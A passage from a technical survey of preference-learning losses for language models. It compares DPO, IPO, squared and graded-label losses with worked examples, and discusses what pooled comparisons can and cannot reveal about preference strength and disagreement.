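| Logistic | Yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The figure of 0.00066 follows from the gap of 73.2. With β = 0.1, the margin is v = 0.1 × 73.2 = 7.32, so σ(v) is 0.99934 and the curvature of the logistic loss, σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.00066. A margin of this size implies that 99.93% of judges would agree on a typical pair. The gap also means that training multiplied the odds of winner against loser by about 10³², compared with about 100 for the squared loss.

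These curvatures are with respect to v, but the theorem uses curvature with respect to the log-ratio gap, which introduces a factor of β². On that scale, the curvature is 0.0000066 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss, and the squared loss's advantage grows from about 3,000-fold to about 76,000-fold. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the last term of the bound is about 1.1 for the squared loss and more than 10³⁴ for the logistic loss. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the logistic run, but that alone doesn't imply a bad policy. The theory is consistent with the collapse but doesn't prove that low curvature caused it.

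The squared loss's gap of 4.7 is odd because, with β = 0.5, the target for each label is a gap of 2. A policy that minimises the squared loss can't have an average gap above that target, since scaling all its gaps down would then reduce the loss. The average comes from a single batch of 32 comparisons, which may explain some of the excess. The loss may also have been far from its minimum, or the figure may come from a run with β = 0.1, where the target would be 10.

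### Why the results differ

| | Tang and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | Under 1 billion | 6.9 billion | 770 million |
| Training steps | 20,000 | About 720 | 20,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 or 0.00003 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| Values of β | 0.01 to 100 | Seven | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
| Judge | The model that labelled the data | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
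| Main comparison | Win rate against KL | Win rate against KL | Win rate against steps |

The results are consistent if quality follows nearly the same curve against distance for every loss, but some losses move the policy along that curve faster than others. Tang and colleagues pooled runs with many values of β, so every loss had runs on both sides of the peak. Agarwal and colleagues trained with each loss for a long time at one β, and the logistic loss went far past the peak while the squared loss stayed close to it. On this reading, a bounded target makes the last checkpoint more likely to be near the best one without improving the best one, provided that β is large enough for the target to take effect before quality falls.

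Agarwal and colleagues never tried β = 10, where the logistic loss did best in Tang and colleagues' first experiment. But among the values they tried, the logistic loss did best at the smallest, so there is no sign that a larger β would have raised its peak, though it might have delayed the collapse.

Their learning rate probably mattered more. It was 3 to 10 times Tang and colleagues' for the same number of steps. It also rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps, and performance with the logistic loss began to collapse at about the time the rate reached its maximum. A lower rate might have delayed the collapse considerably. If the training set was the usual 92,000 comparisons, the collapse began after about 0.7 of a pass, and the run continued for six more passes. An unbounded target does most harm when the model sees the same labels repeatedly, as it did in those later passes.

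A developer who tests checkpoints during training would stop the logistic run near step 2,000 and lose little. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps and keeps the final model would do much better with the squared loss.

Model size may explain some of the severity, since the smaller models in Rafailov and colleagues' runs deteriorated sooner. The judge may also have contributed, because Agarwal and colleagues told it to prefer very short, high-quality summaries, and DPO is known to lengthen answers as training continues. If the summaries lengthened here, the judge would have penalised the logistic runs for length as well as for other faults.

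### Newer models

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned each method separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO 91.4%, up from 35.6% for the starting model. With 500 test posts, the standard error is more than a percentage point, so the two methods are indistinguishable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on more varied tasks, DPO scored 19.0% and IPO 19.1% on the ArenaHard benchmark. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled score of the eight methods on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but its lead was too small to suggest a general advantage.

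They found a clearer difference between losses that depend on the margin between two responses and losses that score each response separately. The margin-based losses did better with both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B. Among the margin-based losses, no choice of f was consistently better than the others. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding of similar peaks, but the comparison used each method's best settings, so it doesn't show what happens when training goes on too long.

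*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) tests overtraining by taking Llama-3-8B-Instruct through up to four passes over the summarisation data at β = 0.01 and comparing it with the starting model. The paper compares DPO, χPO and its own method, SquaredPO. All three use the logistic loss but differ in the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO uses the KL penalty, χPO uses Huang and colleagues' χ² penalty, and SquaredPO uses a penalty containing a squared logarithm. SquaredPO is named after that logarithm and does not use the squared loss.

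| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO remained stable without a bounded target. If z is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the method replaces DPO's log z with (log z)/z, which becomes far more negative as z approaches zero. With β = 0.01 and the winner's probability unchanged, SquaredPO has to cut the loser's probability to 1.4% of its original value to reach a margin of 3, while DPO has to cut it to about 10⁻¹³⁰ of that value. If the winner's probability drops to 1% of its original value, the margin shrinks by 4.6 under SquaredPO and by 0.05 under DPO. Under SquaredPO, raising the winner's probability beyond 2.7 times its original value doesn't increase the margin any further.

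Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO. This makes it hard to argue that a bounded target is necessary for stability. But no method, including SquaredPO, ever did much better than the starting model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for their own method.

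*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with a Llama model and with models of 7 billion parameters. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was worse than the best one available. This loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training, as Rafailov and colleagues had found with older models. To decide when to stop, a developer needs to generate responses and have someone judge them. The paper's own method kept its win rate stable by using an ensemble of two or three models, but it generates responses more slowly than DPO.

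Neither of these 2026 experiments includes the squared loss, so the direct evidence that it resists long training still comes from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters released before 2024. Most of that evidence comes from experiments on summarising Reddit posts, and language models did all the judging. No experiment in this section trains DPO and IPO on a recent model for several passes over the data, tunes β for each, and reports every checkpoint. The experiments also don't measure whether the trained margins match how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a stable win rate is no evidence that a loss has recovered preference strength.

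## Losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better"

Because a single win-or-lose label can't show how strong a preference is, some developers also ask annotators how much better the winner is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators grade each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in one direction or the other, with no option for a tie. Under their guidelines, "slightly better" is only for minor differences or matters of taste, while "much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other isn't. A grade therefore measures how serious a difference is under those guidelines. It may correlate with η and with felt intensity but is not the same as either.

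### Soft labels

One way to use a grade is to convert it into a probability p and train on

−p log σ(v) − (1 − p) log σ(−v),

where v is the winner's margin. The best margin for one label is log(p/(1 − p)). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". The corresponding margins are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. All are finite, so soft labels give a bounded target even when every annotator agrees.

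The developer's choice of probabilities determines these sizes. Changing 0.95 to 0.99 raises the top margin from 2.94 to 4.60, although the annotators' judgements stay the same. A developer could instead estimate p as the rate at which a second annotator agrees with a label of that grade. p is then a reasonable guess at η for a pair with one label.

With many labels per pair, however, this counts disagreement twice. Suppose 80% of people prefer y, and everyone rates their preferred response "slightly better". The average target is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the margin is 0.62 instead of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. This is equivalent to label smoothing with an error rate of 25%.

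### Offsets

*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* makes the winner's required lead depend on the grade. Its loss is −log σ(v − m), where v is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is an offset, such as 3, 2, 1 or 0 for the four grades. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. It adds random noise to each response's score and shows that σ(v − m) is the probability that the winner's noisy score leads by more than m.

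When all judgements on a pair have the same offset, the slope of the expected loss is zero where η σ(m − v) = (1 − η) σ(m + v). Writing o for the odds η/(1 − η), this becomes a quadratic equation in e^v, with the solution

v = log( [e^m (o − 1) + √(e^(2m) (o − 1)² + 4o)] / 2 ).

At η = 0.8, an offset of m = 1 raises the best margin from 1.39 to 2.15. The increase is 0.76 rather than the full 1 because the offset applies to whichever response wins, so it also strengthens the downward push from judgements for y′. At an even split, the two effects cancel and the margin stays at zero. The offset adds 0.33 at η = 0.6 and 0.96 at η = 0.953.

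For a single pair with a known offset, reversing this recovers η. The margin alone isn't enough to recover η when offsets differ between pairs. In the running example, B over C with an offset of 3 would get a margin of 3.54, while A over B with no offset would get 3.00, although people prefer A to B much more consistently.

When the model memorises a label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so an offset doesn't give the margin a finite target. If training stops when the loss has the same slope for every pair, the difference between any two pairs' margins equals the difference between their offsets. Simply adding the offset is therefore correct for memorised labels, but averaged labels need the formula above.

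### Weights

Wang and colleagues propose multiplying the logistic loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade. If this weight depends only on the pair, it scales the pair's whole expected loss, so the best margin is still the log-odds. The weight matters only when the model can't fit every pair at once.

A weight that depends on who won does change the margin. If judgements for y have average weight w₁ and judgements for y′ have average weight w₀, the best margin is

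v = log(η/(1 − η)) + log(w₁/w₀).

If 80% of labels prefer y and the 20% against it are weighted double, y's margin is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 instead of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This restates Gans's result for the weighted log score in terms of margins. In the data of Wang and colleagues, each pair has one combined label, so a single weight applies to the whole pair. But a network that gives similar pairs similar margins averages over labels in both directions, and those labels may have different grades and therefore different weights.

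Gans also points out that multiplying both weights by the same constant leaves the best report unchanged but changes how much the data count relative to any regularisation. With the v²/8 penalty used earlier, for example, one label of weight 3 gives a margin of 1.76, the same as three unanimous labels of weight 1.

The table compares the three designs for a pair where 80% of people prefer y, so the log-odds are 1.39 in every row. It uses the soft labels and offsets above, and weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better".

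| Grade from the 80% | Grade from the 20% | Soft labels | Offsets | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | Slightly | 0.62 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Significantly | Significantly | 1.21 | 4.10 | 1.39 |
| Significantly | Slightly | 1.45 | 4.11 | 2.48 |
| Slightly | Significantly | 0.45 | 2.11 | 0.29 |

With offsets, the minority's grade has little effect, because once y leads, each judgement for y′ already reduces that lead almost as strongly as it can. With weights, the result depends on the ratio between the two sides' grades, so a grade that both sides share has no effect.

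All three designs can put the less popular response ahead if its supporters give higher grades. If the majority says "slightly better" and the minority says "significantly better", this happens when η is below 0.75 with weights, 0.64 with soft labels and 0.57 with offsets. This reversal is an error if the aim is to recover η, but it might be right if the grades measured intensity on a scale that everyone shared.

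### Ratings that keep their sign

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rating of each response. Its first method, RDPO, computes the gap between the ratings, the winner's minus the loser's, and subtracts it from the margin inside the logistic loss. Unlike an offset based on a grade, this gap can be negative, which happens when the annotator picks the lower-rated response.

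Let g be the scaled rating gap between y and y′. The expected loss is the ordinary logistic loss with v − g in place of v, so the best margin is exactly the log-odds plus g. For example, when η = 0.8 and g = 1, the best margin is 2.39.

If the ratings equal the latent scores and have full weight, the running example's gaps become 6, 2 and 8, and doubling β restores the original policy. If the ratings put A, B and C at equal intervals of 2, the gaps become 5, 3 and 8, which no β can correct. RIPO, a squared-loss version, adds g to η − ½ in the same way.

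The third method, ML-RDPO, adds the penalty (v − g)²/(2V) to DPO's loss, where v is the margin, g is the rating gap and V is the assumed variance of the rating gaps. The best margin satisfies σ(v) + (v − g)/V = η, so it stays within V of the rating gap and is finite even when the preference is unanimous. At η = 0.8, g = 1 and V = 1, the best margin is 1.06, which is between the rating gap and the log-odds.

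Viano and colleagues prove that ratings can greatly reduce the data needed if the gaps between ratings are close to the latent gaps. A standard bound for DPO contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 4 this is about nine million, and RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid the exponential factor. The theorem does not establish whether ratings measure preference strength this accurately.

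### Ordered categories

Afsharrad and colleagues object that soft labels, offsets and weights don't come with a model of how people choose grades. They propose the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ranked categories. It assumes that a judge perceives the gap v plus logistic noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Training estimates the thresholds between intervals together with the scores. A grade between thresholds a and b has probability

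σ(b − v) − σ(a − v),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose there are two grades in each direction, no ties, and thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. The running example then gives these shares of judgements:

| Pair | First much better | First slightly better | Second slightly better | Second much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, gap 1 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
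| A and B, gap 3 | 73.1% | 22.2% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

If people grade this way and the thresholds are right, the expected loss is lowest at the true gap. Graded labels also give more information about large gaps than win-or-lose labels do. People prefer A to B in 95.3% of judgements, which is close to 100%, but they label A "much better" in only 73.1%. For this pair, each graded label carries about 4.4 times as much information about the gap as a win-or-lose label.

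With thresholds fixed at 0 and 2, the loss on a single "slightly better" label is lowest at a score gap of 1, the midpoint of the interval. If the thresholds are learned and every gap in the training data lies inside the right interval, the loss has no finite minimum point. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same constant above 1 keeps each gap inside its interval but moves it further from the edges, so noise is less likely to carry it across. In the example above, the recorded grade starts with a probability of 0.46. Doubling everything raises this to 0.76, and multiplying by five raises it to 0.99. The loss keeps falling as the constant grows, so training pushes scores and thresholds to grow without bound, much as scores do under the logistic loss when one side always wins.

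Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds, and the penalty's weight then helps set the scale of the margins. The penalty doesn't guarantee a finite optimum for every dataset, although they say it does. If a pair's only label is the top grade and nothing else constrains its scores, its loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, even with fixed thresholds.

*Ordinal* can also describe the scale used to rate individual responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over whole-number ratings and maximises the probability that the winner's rating is higher. This can recover η, but η does not determine the average gap between the ratings. For example, if y′ always gets 5 and y gets 9 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, y wins 80% of the time and its rating is 2.4 higher on average.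 Replacing 9 and 1 with 6 and 4 leaves η unchanged but reduces the average gap to 0.6. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models.

### Gains in accuracy and evidence about strength

Most experiments with graded losses measure how often a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, or how often a judge prefers the trained policy's answers.

| Test | No grades | Offsets | Weights |
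|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70B reward model, RewardBench accuracy | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from a model trained on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, 70B model trained with DPO, Arena Hard | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| Amini and colleagues, 6B summariser, wins against DPO | 50 | 53.6 | – |

Weighting improves reward-model scores by about 1 point. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint to report, so small differences need caution. The three DPO versions are indistinguishable on Arena Hard, and all score below the starting model's 55.7. The figure for Amini and colleagues is an average over five sampling temperatures, with 100 prompts each. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at those temperatures. Their results were clearer when they trained models to write positive film reviews or avoid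 toxic text, especially with little data. But in those experiments a classifier supplied the offsets, and classifier scores also measured success.

Viano and colleagues report that, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO and ML-RDPO had higher average win rates than the other methods they compared, including DPO, IPO and a method that uses only ratings. These win rates again measure the quality of the answers.

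*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) separates the effect of grades from that of other changes. On 800 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with offsets equal to the grade won 54.8% of comparisons against DPO, and one trained with the version from Amini and colleagues won 52.8%. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.6% and 51.4%. The paper's own method also adjusts for response length and divides v − m by a learned scale for each prompt. With the larger model, it won 65.3% with the learned scale and 56.6% without it. SimPO, which adjusts for length and uses no grades, won 58.9%, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the grades.

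The learned scale also changes what the margin means. At η = 0.8 and m = 1, the best margin is 1.55 if the scale is 0.5 and 3.46 if it is 2. Separating the scale from the scores requires several suitable comparisons for the same prompt, and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the main training set have them. The method therefore estimates the scale from features of the prompts. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures annotators' uncertainty.

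Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether their model predicts the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs with seven possible levels, including ties, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds afterwards to models trained with offsets, weights or soft labels gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%. These are weak competitors. In HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, about 22% of pairs have no overall preference and 33% have a slight one, so always guessing "no preference" would score about 22% and 55%. The ordered logit does learn something about grades, but less than the comparison with the other losses suggests. (On validation data it scored about 55% and 85%.)

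The method's benchmark accuracy was mixed. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of twelve combinations of model, training set and benchmark. Another test shifted the training grades by one level. Even with every label shifted, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original labels. The paper presents this as robustness to noise, but it also means that a high RewardBench score is poor evidence that a model has learned the grades correctly.

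They also report that the new model's wrong predictions on RewardBench had an average margin of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because the penalty on thresholds limits the new model's scores, while the ordinary model trained for eight passes without such a limit. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one pass.

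### Whether annotators use grades alike

Using one set of offsets or thresholds for all annotators assumes that "much better" means the same thing to everyone. Suppose one annotator says it when the perceived gap exceeds 1 and another when it exceeds 3. For a true gap of 2, the first says "much better" 73% of the time and the second 27%, even if they have identical preferences. A model with shared thresholds would fit this difference as noise.

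Annotators in Wang and colleagues' raw data agreed moderately on signed grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, discarded the pair if these still spanned more than two points, and dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. This filtering improved the reward model's accuracy, but it also removed many of the pairs on which people are most divided, so the remaining labels make preferences look more consistent than they are.

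Filtering may also affect the most direct test of whether grades predict agreement. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator at a time on pairs from a related dataset, HelpSteer3. When the other annotators all chose the same winner with an average grade of at most 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. When their average grade was higher, the held-out annotator agreed in all of the nearly 4,000 cases.

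If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter as HelpSteer2-Preference, the filter alone would produce this perfect agreement. An average above 1.5 requires at least one grade of 2 or more. Any vote for the other response would be at least three points from that grade, so the filter would have removed it. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that stronger grades predict more reproducible choices. They say the test doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced or how to convert them into probabilities.

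### Response times

People often choose faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times may reveal strength without a rating scale. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a choice as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches a boundary for one of the two options. A stronger preference makes the evidence accumulate faster.

In the simplest version, with suitable units, gaps of 1, 3 and 4 produce average decision times of 0.92, 0.60 and 0.48. Widening the gap from 3 to 4 hardly changes η but cuts the average time by a fifth, so times remain informative when nearly everyone chooses the same response. Dividing 2η − 1 by the average time gives 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, which are exactly proportional to the true gaps.

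*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds loss functions on this model. It shows that when rewards are a linear function of known features, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of its method grows only polynomially. The experiments use preferences between images. Decision time is harder to measure for long texts, because the recorded time also includes reading, and people read at different speeds.

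*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of each annotator's response times. It trains the model to give larger score gaps to comparisons that the annotator answered faster. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance.

They also measured strength separately from accuracy, using the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the score gaps. This is a lenient test. In the running example, with the three responses equally common, the correlation would be 1 for the logistic fit, 0.997 for the squared loss and 0.91 even for the hinge.

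The result was different with real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, and tested the reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent filling in categories and justifications. Stated grades raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Random rankings beat the standard Bradley–Terry baseline on MultiPref's own test set, so part of the method's benefit comes from regularisation. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed helped most, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. This agreement is a coarse estimate of η, and measuring it requires several people to judge the same pair.

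## When people disagree: what no loss on pooled comparisons can recover

Even a perfect estimate of η is not enough to determine why judges disagree. Suppose y beats y′ with probability 0.731. Everyone may prefer y mildly, by a latent gap of 1, and pick y′ 27% of the time only because of noise. Or 73% of people may strongly prefer y and 27% strongly prefer y′, and each person always picks their favourite. A developer would do well to train for y in the first case, but in the second it might make more sense to give different people different answers.

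Pooled labels have the same distribution in both cases, because each label is an independent draw that favours y with probability 0.731. The logistic loss gives a margin of 1.00 in both, the squared loss 0.46 and the hinge loss 1, and collecting more labels doesn't help tell the cases apart. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that any test that tries to distinguish two such cases from anonymous labels is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. They also describe a third possibility, that many judges have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer. If 46% of people always pick y and 54% flip a coin, y again wins 73% of the time.

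Asking the same person twice separates the first two cases. Two different people disagree 39% of the time in both, but one person asked twice gives different answers 39% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Saravanan and colleagues show that the disagreement rate between people minus the rate within one person measures lasting disagreement. This difference equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer, scored +1 for y and −1 for y′. Repeats don't measure intensity, because the 27% would pick y′ every time whether they cared a great deal or hardly at all.

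Real datasets probably contain both noise and lasting disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts who judged each pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme in another dataset, PluriHarms. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of careless ones to remove.

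### A mild majority and a strong minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects a judgement but that the reward model never receives, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge followed.

They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

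Suppose there are 100 students with these preferences:

| Students | Number | Preferred answer | Gain per student | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 55 | Leave the grant out | 1 | 55 |
| Lower-income | 45 | Mention the grant | 10 | 450 |

If every student picks the answer they prefer, leaving the grant out wins 55% of the comparisons. Its margin is 0.20 under the logistic loss, 0.10 under the squared loss and 1 under the hinge loss, so all three score it higher, even though its total utility is about an eighth of the other answer's. If the lower-income students gained 0.5 instead of 10, their total would fall to 22.5 and leaving the grant out would be the better answer. The labels would be the same, so no method that uses only the labels can pick the better answer in both cases.

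Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm always ranks responses by their average utility, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They also show that the logistic loss does rank them this way if individuals' deviations from each response's average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The students violate this condition because they differ far more about the grant information than about whatever would replace it.

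Adding up students' utilities to get totals like 55 and 450 treats a unit of utility as worth the same for every student, which is partly a moral judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be quite dangerous in some settings.

### Losses as voting rules

When there are more than two responses and judges compare every pair equally often, the logistic loss ranks the responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each person chooses consistently, a response's average win rate is the average, over people, of the share of responses each person ranks below it. A person's favourite therefore gets the same score from them whether they prefer it strongly or only slightly.

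This gives annotators a reason to misreport. An annotator who wants P to win and sees Q as its main rival can help P by voting against Q in every comparison, even when they prefer Q to the other response.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, match losses to voting rules more broadly. They class the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as "Borda-like", meaning they resemble ranking by average win rate. The exponential and hinge losses fit this description only loosely. Suppose X beats Y 57% of the time and Z 80% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, X wins 68.5% overall and Y 66.5%, but the exponential loss gives them the same score. The hinge loss tied B and C in the example with latent scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, although B has the higher average win rate. The squared loss, which they don't cover, ranks exactly by average win rate.

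They also propose two new losses. One targets Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. For a single pair its expected value, at a temperature of 1, is

η + (1 − 2η)σ(v).

This loss is the expected absolute error from the first section with q = σ(v), so the best margin is infinite whenever the judges aren't evenly split. In the example with P, Q and R, it correctly puts P first, unlike the smooth losses compared earlier, but it discards preference strength. It also isn't convex, so training may not find the best ranking.

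The other loss targets Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents each response beats and ignores the size of each victory. The expected loss for a pair is −(2η − 1)s(v) plus a small penalty on v², where s is an increasing function bounded by −1 and 1. But the factor 2η − 1 weights each contest by the size of its majority, as Kemeny's rule does. An and colleagues prove a link to Copeland's rule, but the wins in their theorem are wins in the learned ranking, not majorities among the judges.

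| Loss | Ranking rule | Best margin at η = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Average win rate | 0.10 |
| Logistic | Average win rate, if pairs are equally common | 0.20 |
| Exponential | Roughly average win rate | 0.10 |
| Hinge | Roughly average win rate, with ties | 1 |
| Soft Kemeny | Fewest contradicted judgements | Infinite |
| Soft Copeland | Close to Kemeny's rule when s is steep and the penalty small | Depends on the penalty |

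With only two responses, every rule in the table is a majority vote, so none of them would rescue the Pell Grant information.

Disagreement causes a further problem when judges pick a favourite from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each judge sees two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split their votes evenly between two responses, so the three responses win 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Training with the logistic loss for several options then gives the less popular kind a higher score, by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

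In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in a real reward model. Their simulated annotators favoured GPT-4's answers to one prompt about 70% of the time. When each training question had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell below 50%.

Training on pairs avoids the problem for reward models and DPO, but not for SLiC-HF, which leaves the reference policy out of the margin. Xu and colleagues consider 10 interchangeable answers of a popular kind and 100 of an unpopular kind. A margin of 1 makes each popular answer 2.7 times as likely as each unpopular one, but the popular kind still gets only 21% of the total probability if nothing else constrains the policy.

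### Whether noise reveals intensity

The students above never made mistakes, but in random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry, people do, and they make fewer when they care more. Suppose each student follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing the better answer equal the student's gain from it. Higher-income students then prefer the answer that leaves the grant out 73.1% of the time, while lower-income students prefer the one that mentions it 99.995% of the time. Only 40% of the pooled judgements favour leaving it out, so under every loss the answer that mentions the grant, which has the higher total utility, now ranks first.

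The correction is limited because a probability can't exceed 1. A gain of 10 moves a student's choice probability only 2.2 times as far from one half as a gain of 1 does. With 70 higher-income and 30 lower-income students, leaving the grant out is chosen in 51% of judgements, although the total gain is 70 from leaving it out and 300 from including it.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reject the premise that noise measures importance, since people can be as unanimous about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice. They prove that no algorithm trained only on win-or-lose labels can always find the model a developer likes best. This is true even for a single person with consistent preferences, because the labels don't show which prompts matter most.

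Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. Training on these amounts cut the squared error in predicting held-out amounts by 56% compared with DPO. A model trained on stated payments has an advantage at predicting them, so this is modest evidence that the payments measure importance. They also suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts annotators on one scale but removes any difference in how much they care overall, which is how the two groups of students differ.

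### How much utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept the random-utility premise and ask how badly a method can still do. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds equal to β times the utility gap. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The bounds below assume unlimited data and treat each prompt separately.

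If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. Take β = 5, and suppose 2.5% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority's strong preferences and the majority's faint ones then balance, so every pair of responses splits the judgements evenly. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, but its average utility is 0.025 and that of the others is 0.010.

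| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column covers picking the response with the highest average win rate, which is what RLHF and DPO do without a KL penalty. The true worst case for this choice lies between the values in the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the best possible guarantee.

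The results are much worse when the policy must stay near a reference policy. For RLHF, the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose β = 10 and there are three responses: a popular one, a mediocre one and a niche one. Of every 1,000 users, 999 give them utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, and one gives them 0, 0 and 1. Against the popular response, the niche one wins 0.10% of the time and the mediocre one 0.06%. If the popular response is 2,000 times as common in the comparisons as either of the others, the reward model's scores for the other two depend mostly on these win rates, so it scores the niche response above the mediocre one.

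Suppose the reference policy almost never produces the popular response, so the KL limit leaves a choice between the other two. RLHF moves towards the niche response, even though its average utility is 0.001 and the mediocre response's is 0.1. Judges also prefer the mediocre response to the niche one 73% of the time. The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match.

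They show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the limit. Those policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the learned policy can't fall too far behind it.

### Several labels from each person

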